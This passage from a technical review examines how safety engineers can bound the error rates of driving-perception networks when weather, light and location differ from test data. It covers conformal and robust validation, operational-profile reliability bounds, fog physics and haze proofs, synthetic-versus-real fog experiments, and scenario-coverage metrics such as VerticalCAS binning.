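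For the detector, if the operator collected 28 million independent observations under the test mix, the radius would fall to about 0.0003, but the winter mix would still be 0.35 away. A longer record makes the estimate of the old mix more precise but doesn't affect how far the new mix is from it. Li and colleagues add that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

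Differences between past winters can provide such information. An operator could fix a central mix using older records, measure how far each of the last ten winters was from it, and take the largest distance as the radius. If the next winter is exchangeable with those ten, the probability that it falls outside this radius is at most 1 in 11. This is conformal prediction again, with whole winters as the data points. The operator needs 19 winters for 95% confidence and 999 for 99.9%, however many hourly readings each winter contains. A warming climate or a new bus route would break the exchangeability.

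### Robust Validation

Without a record of past changes, an engineer might look at variation within the test data and assume that future data could shift by a similar amount. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed a procedure based on this idea. Their models output a set of possible answers for each input, and coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

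1. Choose the smallest group of data worth protecting, as a share δ of the whole.
2. Pick a random direction in the space of inputs and cut the data into slabs perpendicular to it. Find the slab with the worst coverage among those that contain at least a share δ of the data.
3. Repeat for many directions. Raise the permitted error, which enlarges the sets of answers, until the worst slab reaches the required coverage in most directions.
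4. Find the f-divergence radius that would have led to the same permitted error.

A faster version uses only one direction. It fits a linear regression of the errors on the inputs on half of the data, then protects the other half along the direction in which the errors grow fastest.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the target is 95% coverage, and the worst slab reaches it only when overall coverage is 98%. The radius is then the smallest divergence that can raise the failure rate from 2% to 5%. For χ² divergence, that is (0.05 − 0.02)² / (0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.046. The guarantee holds for any shift in the errors up to that radius, including shifts that do not resemble a slab.

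Cauchois and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers. Other researchers had built new test sets for the benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original process as carefully as they could, but classifiers did worse on the new images. Ordinary conformal prediction, which uses no radius, covered 88% of cases on the new CIFAR-10 set instead of the intended 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet set instead of 90%. With an estimated radius, coverage was consistently higher and the sets of answers weren't much larger. This experiment is the most relevant one for an engineer without deployment data, because the procedure estimated the radius from the original data alone.

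They also reweighted nine regression datasets to simulate shifts of various strengths. They fixed the radius at 0.01, roughly the median χ² divergence of the shifts they then tested, so the experiment did not test how well the radius can be estimated. On five of the nine datasets, average coverage rose from below the intended 95% to above it. The reported divergences for those five range from 0.02 to 3.65, all above the radius, so the theorem did not guarantee this result. One possible explanation is that the errors shifted less than the inputs did. On three others, where the shifts were larger, the procedure did not reliably restore coverage.

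The image results are encouraging, but a new test set built to match the old one is a milder shift than a change of season. The procedure can also find only variation that is already in the data, so if there are no foggy images, none of its slabs will be foggy. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating plausible shifts "in our view well-motivated, but still heuristic", and list the right level of robustness as the most glaring open question. They prove that the one-direction version finds the worst shift, but only under strong assumptions, including that the same direction is worst at every error threshold.

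An ODD could improve the procedure by supplying more meaningful groups than random slabs. For the four-condition detector, the groups could be its conditions and parts of them. The choice of δ then matters a great deal:

| Smallest group protected (δ) | Worst group of that size | Miss rate in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | All rainy nights | 6% |
| 20% | All nights and a third of rainy days | 2.35% |
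| 50% | All nights, all rainy days and some dry days | 1.34% |

The winter miss rate is 1.83%, so someone who chose a δ of 50% would have been unprotected. A δ of 20% is small enough because it protects against every mix in which no condition is more than five times as common as in the test data, and rainy nights become exactly five times as common in winter. Choosing δ therefore means deciding how many times more common a condition could become, and the validation data don't contain that number.

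### Tests that don't match the operational profile

Software-reliability researchers have studied this ratio for a different purpose. They call the probability of each kind of input in real use the operational profile, which is much the same as a condition mix. Statistical testing normally has to match this profile, meaning that a test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate what reliability a developer can still claim when the test profile differs from the operational one.

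Their main application is nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. At the British power station Sizewell B, engineers tested the computer-based protection system in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000. If a system passes N tests without failure and the profiles match, the failure probability is at most about ln(1/α)/N with confidence 1 − α. For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.1%.

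Now divide the tests into classes, with nᵢ tests in class i, an unknown failure probability qᵢ, and a share pᵢ of real operation. A failure-free record leaves open any combination of failure probabilities with

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α).

The failure probability in operation is Σ pᵢqᵢ. It is largest if all the failures are in the class with the most operation per test, which gives the bound

max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α).

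This bound is the matched bound multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in testing. S is 5 for the detector's conditions in winter, so 3,000 tests give the same bound as 600 tests would if the shares matched.

Rare classes can make S very large. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the rarest of five classes has 6 of the 3,000 tests, or 0.2%. A total variation radius of 0.1 would allow its share of operation to reach 10.2%, which raises the bound 51-fold, from 0.1% to 5.1%. The formula is conservative, and the exact figure is 4.0%. Adding 300 tests to that class reduces the worst-case increase to about 2.3-fold, which occurs if the next-rarest class's share of operation rises by 0.1 instead. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, restores the original 0.1%.

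So extra tests can make up for not knowing the frequencies exactly. Take an emergency braking function that has passed 3,000 tests with the detector's test mix. On the estimated winter mix, its failure bound is 0.5%, and within a radius of 0.10 around that mix it is 0.83%. To bring the bound back to 0.1% for every mix within the radius, each condition needs 3,000 times its largest possible share:

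| Condition | Tests passed | Largest share within the radius | Tests needed | Extra tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 2,100 | 45% | 1,350 | 0 |
| Rainy day | 450 | 35% | 1,050 | 600 |
| Dry night | 360 | 35% | 1,050 | 690 |
| Rainy night | 90 | 25% | 750 | 660 |

That's 1,950 extra tests, all of which the function must pass. With no information about frequencies, it would need 3,000 tests in each condition, or 12,000 in total. Knowing the winter mix to within 0.10 saves about 7,000 tests.

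*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) extends this kind of accounting to systems already in use, updating the bound on risk and the allocation of further tests as the observed profile changes. Instead of input classes, Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, uses the change in how often each segment of a program's code runs, and in some cases obtains a bound that holds for any change of profile. This method would probably help little with a neural network, which typically runs the same code on a rainy image as on a dry one.

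### Evidence from another season

An operator may have little data from the new season but good reason to think it is easier than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much the old evidence counts in this case. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs instead of a complete prior distribution, and the method uses the worst prior consistent with them. The method requires a level of confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old, but it does not require a radius.

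In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. The assessor wants to support the claim that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, after which more winter data make little difference. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

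The reason for the 90% is that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter operation and only 9% of summer operation. But lower exposure to known adverse scenarios doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Suppose the vehicle fails in 0.2% of adverse scenarios and 0.01% of the others. The failure rate is then 0.037% in winter and 0.027% in summer, as the assessor hoped. But summer also brings more cyclists, and trees in leaf that hide pedestrians. If these raise the failure rate in the other scenarios to 0.03%, the overall summer rate is 0.045%, higher than in winter. The advantage disappears once the failure rate in the other scenarios slightly more than doubles. The adverse scenarios could also be harder in summer, even though they are rarer.

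The paper has no formula that turns 14% and 9% into a confidence of 90%. It suggests using its representativeness measure for this in future, but a measure of how often scenarios occur wouldn't detect that a listed scenario had become harder. The premise also doesn't help someone moving in the opposite direction, from summer tests to a winter deployment, where exposure to adverse scenarios goes up.

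The result can be very sensitive to this confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles in one city without a fatality. Given a strong prior belief in its safety, that's enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. They then ask how many fatality-free miles it needs in a second city to support the same claim:

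| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the car needs more miles in the second city than it did in the first, partly because the strong prior belief applied only to the first city. A much longer record in the first city can even increase the number of miles needed in the second. The worst-case prior includes a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city and just short of acceptable in the second, and each further safe mile in the first city makes this combination relatively more likely.

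Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the 1,000 winter scenarios would count for about 945 summer ones instead of 120. With two classes, adverse and other, the shares change from 14% and 86% to 9% and 91%, so S is 0.91/0.86, or 1.06. The two kinds of confidence aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably arises because Bishop and Povyakalo assume that the failure probability within each class is the same in testing and operation, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow it to change with the season. Good records of condition frequencies can't show which assumption is right, because that depends on how each condition affects the sensors and the scene.

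## How do limits on fog, rain and light translate into sensor data?

For fog, a physical law converts a limit on visibility into a limit on how much a camera's pixels can change, which gives a Wasserstein radius. But an ambiguity set of that radius includes far more than fog, so a guarantee over it is useless. Proving directly that a component tolerates every permitted density of fog works better, though so far researchers have done this only for small networks or with fog models that have no physical units. There is no equally simple law for rain or light, and no law at all for a change of place.

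### From visibility to pixels

An ODD can limit fog by setting a minimum visibility. The International Commission on Illumination defines visibility as the greatest distance at which an observer can recognize a black object of suitable size by day against the horizon, as *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy* (2018) explains. The definition is based on Koschmieder's law, which gives a pixel's brightness in fog:

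I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β is the extinction coefficient, which is larger for thicker fog. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is t, and light from the fog makes up the rest of the pixel's brightness.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use this law to add fog to clear driving images. They define visibility V as the distance at which t falls to 5%, so e^(−βV) = 0.05 and β is about 3/V. A minimum visibility of 150 m therefore limits β to about 0.02 per metre. For a pedestrian 50 m away, t is then at least e^(−1), so at least 37% of the pedestrian's contrast remains. Subtracting J from both sides of the law gives

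|I − J| = (1 − t) · |A − J| ≤ 0.63 · |A − J|.

The pixel's brightness shifts from the object's toward the fog's by at most 63% of the difference between them. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a dark coat with a brightness of 0.2 in fog with a brightness of 0.8 appears no brighter than 0.58.

The law also provides a scale on which equal distances have equal effects, which an ODD's ranges lack. A 150 m drop in visibility lowers t at 50 m by about 2 percentage points if it starts from 1,000 m, but by 24 if it starts from 300 m. Measuring the distance between two fogs as their difference in t weights these changes by their effect, and the sensitivity L in the mix term is then the largest gap |A − J|.

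### A radius for fog

Any way of turning one distribution into another gives an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between them. For fog, the natural way is to pair each clear scene with the same scene in fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset made with the driving simulator CARLA, contains such pairs, with every frame in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

Take the distance between two images to be the largest change in any pixel that shows a point within 50 m. At 150 m visibility, each foggy image is then at most 0.63 times the largest gap |A − J| away from its clear partner. The average over all pairs can't be larger, so

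W₁(foggy, clear) ≤ 0.63 · max |A − J|.

Calculating the shift requires a value for A, the fog brightness. Mohamed and Huang looked at over 2,000 real daytime fog images from two datasets and found an average fog brightness of about 0.64 in one and 0.86 in the other. At 0.86, black pixels differ most from the fog and move by 0.54. A radius of 0.54 therefore covers a deployment that always operates at 150 m visibility, as well as any mix of thinner fogs, because thinner fog moves the pixels less. If there is fog only 10% of the time and the other images match the test data, a radius of 0.054 is enough. The bound gets worse for distant objects, because at 100 m a pixel can move by 86% of its difference from the fog brightness, and the sky disappears completely.

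The bound assumes that the fog is uniform, that the foggy scenes are otherwise the same as the clear ones, and that the law describes the camera correctly. Real fog is patchy, so a sensor on the vehicle could report 150 m of visibility while a thicker bank hides the next junction. Fog also changes the scenes. Mohamed and Huang note that it keeps vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, and that the drivers who do go out turn on their lights.

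*SynFog* (2024) tested its renderer for foggy camera images in a fog chamber. It photographed a colour chart every second as the fog cleared, measured the fog's density with a laser, and rendered the same views. Each colour channel followed the same trend in the renderings as in the photographs. This is good evidence that a renderer can get a colour chart right, but a matching trend doesn't bound the error in a street scene, where the camera also adjusts its exposure. Any departure from the assumptions adds to the residual term.

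Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which cross the fog twice, so at 150 m visibility only e^(−2), or 14%, of the usual power returns from an object 50 m away. The fog also reflects some of the pulse. In the simulation used for *FogDrive*, the sensor records the fog instead of the object whenever the fog's reflection is stronger. If the fog thickens slightly, a recorded point can therefore jump from a pedestrian 50 m away to empty air much closer to the vehicle.

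Visibility also doesn't fully determine what a lidar records. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses droplet sizes to calculate how strongly fog dims and reflects a lidar pulse. It reports that accuracy in detecting cars fell by about 10% in simulated strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface. In moderate fog, an approximation based on visibility alone gave comparable results.

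### Why the radius is useless

Even if all the assumptions hold, the fog radius of 0.54 is too large. Every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so a blank mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every scene. The ambiguity set therefore includes a camera that produces only blank grey images, so a pedestrian detector's worst-case miss rate is 100%.

The radius of 0.054 for occasional fog is hardly better, because a much smaller change can fool a network. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of disturbing images of speed-limit signs. One changes each pixel independently by up to a given amount, in whichever direction does the most harm. The other adds haze with the formula x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where x is a pixel's clear colour, C is the colour of the haze and ε is the amount of haze. This is Koschmieder's law with ε = 1 − t and every pixel at the same distance,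 which is a fair approximation for a close crop of a sign.

For each image, they searched for the smallest disturbance of each kind that made a network misread the sign. The last column converts their haze limits into visibility, assuming the sign is 50 m away.

| Image | Network | Smallest harmful pixel change | Smallest harmful haze (ε) | Equivalent visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.623 | 154 m |
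| 4 | 1B | 0.006 | 0.525 | 201 m |
| 52 | 1A | 0.006 | 0.830 | 85 m |
| 52 | 1B | 0.010 | 0.654 | 141 m |
| 114 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.451 | 250 m |
| 114 | 1B | 0.002 | 0.225 | 588 m |

Haze can shift a pixel by 0.31, if the pixel starts 0.5 away from the haze colour, before network 1A misreads image 4. The worst possible change needs to be only 0.002 to cause a misreading, so the size of a pixel change doesn't determine whether the output changes. An ambiguity set with a radius of 0.054 includes distributions in which every image, including the 90% taken in clear air, has changed by 0.054, which is 27 times the size of that worst-case change.

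A network that tolerates larger pixel changes doesn't always tolerate more haze. On image 52, network 1B tolerates larger pixel changes than 1A but less haze. On image 114, the two have the same pixel limit, but 1A tolerates twice as much haze.

### Proofs over the amount of haze

The visibilities in the table don't depend on a radius. For a sign 50 m away, network 1A reads image 52 correctly at every visibility above 85 m, so it meets a limit of 150 m. On image 4, it narrowly fails to meet that limit.

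Paterson and colleagues prove such results with Marabou, a program that checks whether a set of constraints has a solution. They treat ε as an unknown between 0 and some maximum p, write each pixel as a linear function of ε, and add the network's own calculations as further constraints. Marabou then checks whether any ε lets a wrong label score at least as high as the right one. If none does, the network classifies the image correctly at every haze level up to p, and a binary search narrows down the largest such p. The proof has to cover only a line of images running from the clear picture to solid haze, whereas a ball around a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

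For all 30 sign images tested, ordinary tests at various haze levels found the same limits as the proofs. The results differed in a second experiment, on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. For one picture of a truck, testing found the first mistake at ε = 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network is right again in between, at 0.18 and 0.2. If the truck were 50 m away, the network would be wrong at a visibility of 2 km, right at about 750 m and wrong again at 330 m. The worst-condition bound needed assurance that errors don't jump between tested conditions. A proof over the amount of haze provides this, but for only one image at a time.

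To get from individual images to an error rate, a developer could run the proof on a random sample of scenes. Suppose the component is provably right at every fog density the ODD permits for a share v of all scenes. Errors can then occur only in the remaining scenes, so the error rate is at most 1 − v under any mix of permitted fogs. This bound doesn't require a radius or knowledge of how often each fog density occurs. Because v is estimated from a sample, the developer must add a margin to the bound, which by Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence is 22 percentage points for 30 scenes and 5.5 for 500.

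Paterson and colleagues' proofs cover only small networks, with accuracies of 82% and 85% on the signs and below 50% on CIFAR-10. Their convolutional networks, a more capable design, were over 98% accurate on the signs, but they tested these networks without proving anything about them. They also tested changes in contrast and blur without proofs, and presumably left them out of the proofs because neither formula is linear in ε. Blur can come from grease or water drops on the lens, so it might describe the shuttle's dirty camera. One network performed relatively well in haze but poorly under contrast changes, which shows that one kind of robustness doesn't imply another.

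If the component estimates a quantity, such as the vehicle's position, a simpler approach is to bound its error without modelling the pixels. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues assume that the error grows by at most S for each unit of physical distance from a tested state. If the error is 0.2 m at a tested position and S is 0.05, the error two metres away is at most 0.3 m. They estimate S by sampling densely around the tested positions, and add a margin for the gaps between samples.

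The number of samples the method needs depends on the number of state variables, which is far smaller than the number of pixels. Fog density could be another variable, but the method requires the error to change gradually. That may be true for a position estimate, but it is not true for a label that flips from "truck" to something else.

### Learned models of rain and fog

Uniform haze is a crude model of a whole street scene, and rain has no comparably short formula. Later researchers replaced the formula with a generative model, a network that produces images. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train one to add fog or change the brightness by an amount that depends on a few hidden variables. They connect its output to a classifier and verify the two as a single network.

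In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) train rain and fog filters on separate sets of images, such as sunny days and rainy days, which needn't show the same places. They then try to prove that a steering network's decision stays the same at every filter strength up to a maximum. The table gives the share of images for which each proof succeeded.

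| Effect | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness (Wu and colleagues) | 97% | 96% | 86% |
| Fog (Wu and colleagues) | 84% | 64% | 11% |
| Rain (Yuan and colleagues) | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog (Yuan and colleagues) | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

Wu and colleagues used 100 correctly classified images of 32 × 32 pixels. Their small classifier has two convolutional layers of three filters each, followed by layers of 25 and 10 neurons. They acknowledge that they can't yet verify standard architectures such as ResNet. Yuan and colleagues used 500 driving images of 256 × 128 pixels, which is 32 times as many pixels per image. They managed this with a method that needs less computation but overestimates the range of outputs the network could produce.

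In both cases, a proof can fail even if the network does not, because of Yuan and colleagues' overestimate or Wu and colleagues' limit of 20 minutes per image. A successful proof by Yuan and colleagues shows only that the weather doesn't change the steering decision, which could already have been wrong. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends the approach to brightness and motion blur for a driving controller. It divides the generative model's hidden variables into regions and verifies the controller on each.

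A more serious problem for an ODD is that these strengths have no physical unit. Yuan and colleagues' strongest fog has a filter weight of 0.8, which doesn't correspond to any stated visibility. In Wu and colleagues' model, the same strength can mean different amounts of fog in different images. They also trained their fog model on images with artificial fog, so they verify robustness to a learned copy of a synthetic effect. Converting a strength into metres would take real images labelled with visibility. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) reports that real datasets typically lack such labels, so it adds artificial fog to the driving dataset KITTI at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m.

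### Rendered weather and real weather

Developers can also measure errors on rendered weather instead of relying on proofs. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) did this for 12 algorithms, six that detect objects and six that label every pixel of a scene (segmentation). The detectors ran on 7,480 images and the others on 2,995, in clear air, at seven rain rates and at seven fog densities. Detection worsened roughly linearly as fog thickened, but changed more erratically with rain. Segmentation suffered more from rain than from fog. If errors really are erratic in rain, developers can't reliably predict errors at 3 mm/h from tests at 0 and 5 mm/h. However, the algorithms are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

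All of this depends on whether artificial weather affects a network as real weather does. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset. They trained one on clear images only, one on fog with a visibility of 150 m, and one on a mix of fogs with visibilities from 50 to 300 m. In artificial fog with a visibility of 150 m, both fog-trained detectors had a mean average precision of 0.319, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

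They then ran the detectors on 1,140 real fog images from another dataset, Seeing Through Fog. The fog-trained detectors scored only 0.063 and 0.059, slightly below the 0.065 of the detector trained without fog. In a similar comparison with KITTI images and a different fog renderer, both kinds of training scored about 0.060. If artificial fog were a good substitute for real fog, training on it should have helped.

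Detection is possible on the real images, since a detector trained on some of them scored 0.255 on others from the same dataset. But besides fog, they differ from the Waymo images in region and camera, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to fog. The fog that the renderer reproduces seems to account for little of it. The rest would belong in the residual term, which a limit on visibility doesn't affect.

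Realistic appearance isn't a reliable guide either. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from their new renderer and one from an older renderer, and they chose the new renderer's image in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet the two renderers were about equally useful for training. Detectors trained first on the new renderer's mixed fog and then on real fog scored 0.272, compared with 0.279 for the older renderer.

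### Light and place

An ODD can limit light in lux, but a camera adjusts its exposure, so a tenfold change in lux may leave the image almost the same until the camera reaches the end of its exposure range. A proof about image brightness can therefore support a limit in lux only if it includes a model of the camera. The direction of the light also affects the image, since a low sun casts long shadows and can shine straight into the lens.

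A developer can also treat light as a set of labels. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) simulates an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway in six light settings, which combine morning, evening or night with a clear or overcast sky. A developer can test all six, but the labels don't define a distance between evening and night, and results for both wouldn't cover dusk.

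Chakraborty and colleagues also count geographical location as part of the environment, and the shuttle's ODD permits all of Sweden. No coefficient like β, or even a rough physical scale, measures how much one Swedish town differs from another. There is also no formula for turning a street in one town into the same street in another, so there are no pairs from which to calculate a Wasserstein bound. A developer could list measurable features such as lane width, marking colour and sign height, but combining them into one distance would require arbitrary weights, and the list would still omit most of what a camera records in a street.

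A developer can instead test in a sample of towns and apply the earlier calculation for winters to them. If the 19 tested towns and the operator's town are all chosen at random from the permitted region, the worst error rate among the 19 is an upper bound on the rate in the operator's town with 95% confidence, apart from measurement error. But an operator who goes wherever there's a contract hasn't chosen a town at random, so that confidence level isn't guaranteed.

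## What does scenario coverage establish?

Scenario coverage shows which parts of an ODD the tests have reached. It doesn't bound the component's failure rate in those parts, because one test is usually enough to count a part as covered. An error bound requires many tests in each part or knowledge of how often each part occurs in operation, as well as some evidence about the conditions between test points.

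### Logical and concrete scenarios

A condition is a fixed setting, such as night with 5 mm/h of rain, but a driving test usually involves events. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the road, its users and the weather. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list four levels at which developers describe scenarios. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, and an abstract scenario puts the same description into machine-readable form. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range.

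For the shuttle, a functional scenario might be "a pedestrian steps into the road in the rain". The logical scenario could have a shuttle speed of 5 to 30 km/h, rain of up to 5 mm/h and a pedestrian 10 to 50 m away. One concrete scenario is 20 km/h, 3 mm/h and 25 m. A developer can test only concrete scenarios, and the logical scenario contains infinitely many of them.

Measuring coverage means dividing the ODD into a finite number of parts and counting how many contain a test. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes how the PEGASUS project used a six-layer model, with layers ranging from road geometry to weather, to divide the space of possible tests for automated driving into logical scenarios.

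### Values, pairs and full combinations

The simplest measure of coverage divides each parameter's range into bins and calculates, for one parameter at a time, the share of bins that contain at least one scenario. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 scenarios covered all eight bins for the angle of approach, a score of 100%. But its scenarios have five parameters. If each had eight bins, there would be 32,768 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios could cover at most about 3% of them.

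Tests can also cover every value of each parameter and still miss the worst condition. For the four-condition pedestrian detector, testing on a dry night and a rainy day covers both types of weather and both types of light, but it leaves out rainy nights, when the detector misses 6% of pedestrians.

Pairwise coverage would catch this, because it requires every pair of values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the general version, t-way coverage, as the share of all valid combinations of t values that appear in the data. Pairs can still miss combinations of three. Suppose the detector's ODD also distinguishes slow from fast driving. These four tests cover all 12 pairs:

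- dry, day, slow
- dry, night, fast
- rain, day, fast
- rain, night, slow

None of them is a fast drive on a rainy night. The table shows what covering more would require for an ODD with ten attributes, each with five settings.

| What the tests must cover | Number of items | Items covered by one test | Tests needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single values | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Pairs | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
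| Triples | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| Full combinations | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments are based on single factors or combinations of two or three. The last row shows why.

*Systematic Training and Testing* also defines a measure that compares two datasets directly, the share of t-way combinations in the operating data that never appear in the training data. The same share can be calculated with test data in place of the training data. Any result above zero then means that some operating condition is missing from the tests, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. A result of zero for pairs doesn't ensure that the divergence is finite, since a combination of three values could still be missing.

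All these counts should use the conditions that occurred in the test, which aren't always the ones the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that generate driving scenes from a prompt. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles in it. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requests were fully realized and the other 56 only partly.

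### Hulls and densities

Coverage can also be measured without bins, for example by using the convex hull of the tests, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The hull's size relative to the ODD can serve as a coverage score. But if an ODD allows rain from 0 to 5 mm/h and speeds from 0 to 30 km/h, four tests at the extreme combinations of rain and speed score 100%, even though nothing in between was tested.

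Christensen and colleagues add that a hull can include points outside the ODD. If a rule halves the shuttle's top speed in rain, the shuttle may travel at 30 km/h in dry weather but only 15 km/h in 5 mm/h of rain. A hull around those two points and the slower ones includes 20 km/h in 2 mm/h of rain, which the rule forbids.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews two alternatives. The first draws a sphere around each test and measures how much of the ODD the spheres fill. The result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%, presumably because spheres near the edge extend beyond the ODD. The second, kernel density estimation, puts a smooth bump on each test point and adds the bumps, so that low values show where there are few tests.

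Of these measures, a density estimate comes closest to what is needed to set an ambiguity radius, because it estimates the reference distribution itself. But it contains no information about the deployment. A region with few tests could be one the deployed system never enters or one where it spends half its time.

### Coverage of the domain and coverage of the data

Many developers extract their scenarios from recorded driving. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish between whether such scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD (Type I coverage) and whether they cover all relevant aspects of the recorded data (Type II coverage).

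For type I, they sort scenarios into categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attach tags based on the ODD. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number wanted for each combination, coverage is

Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

with the sum running over all tags and categories. Having more than n examples of one combination doesn't make up for a shortage elsewhere.

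They applied this to HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. With 10 categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so coverage falls below 100% once n exceeds 12. The tags describe the types, positions, speeds and movements of nearby vehicles, but not rain or darkness, so 100% coverage would mean little for an ODD whose main limits are on weather and light.

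One of de Gelder and colleagues' type II measures, the share of time instants that belong to at least one scenario, came to about 75%. In the remaining time, either no other vehicle was nearby or none matched a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) would raise the score to 100% without any new recordings. They point out that two broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also score 100%. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data include all the relevant details. Coverage could still be high if the drones failed to record some vehicles.

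In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) adapt the type I formula to the training data of a learned driving planner. If the aim is 100 examples of a kind of scene and the data contain 40, coverage is 0.4. They reduce the score for more complex scenes, assuming the planner needs more examples of them. The resulting score correlated with the planner's performance, so it is useful for spotting weak areas, but the correlation doesn't bound the error rate.

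### 55 million combinations for a collision-avoidance system

European aviation guidance calls for complete coverage of the ODD. To show how a developer could measure this coverage, Stefani and colleagues used an AI-based version of VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They took the system's five state variables as its ODD and divided each into bins.

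| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

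The reduction to 192,000 comes entirely from the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory. The scenarios keep the intruder in level flight, so its vertical rate needs only one bin. They omit the previous advisory because it doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter and is there to keep the system's advice consistent from one moment to the next.

Both choices narrow the claim. Complete coverage of the 192,000 combinations would not test encounters with a climbing or descending intruder, or the effect of the previous advisory, which can change the system's advice in the same geometry. The existing data cover at most about 0.1% of all 55,296,000 combinations, even if every combination they reach occurred with all nine previous advisories.

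Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations that they considered unable to cause a near mid-air collision, using a threshold of 100 feet of vertical separation. An aircraft climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second. With t seconds to go, it can come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude only if the altitude difference is at most 100 + 53t feet. This limit is about 630 feet at 10 seconds, and it excludes nothing when more than about 26 seconds remain. It holds only if the intruder flies level. If both aircraft could change altitude at the full rate, the limit at 10 seconds would be about 1,170 feet, and some of the removed combinations would have to be restored.

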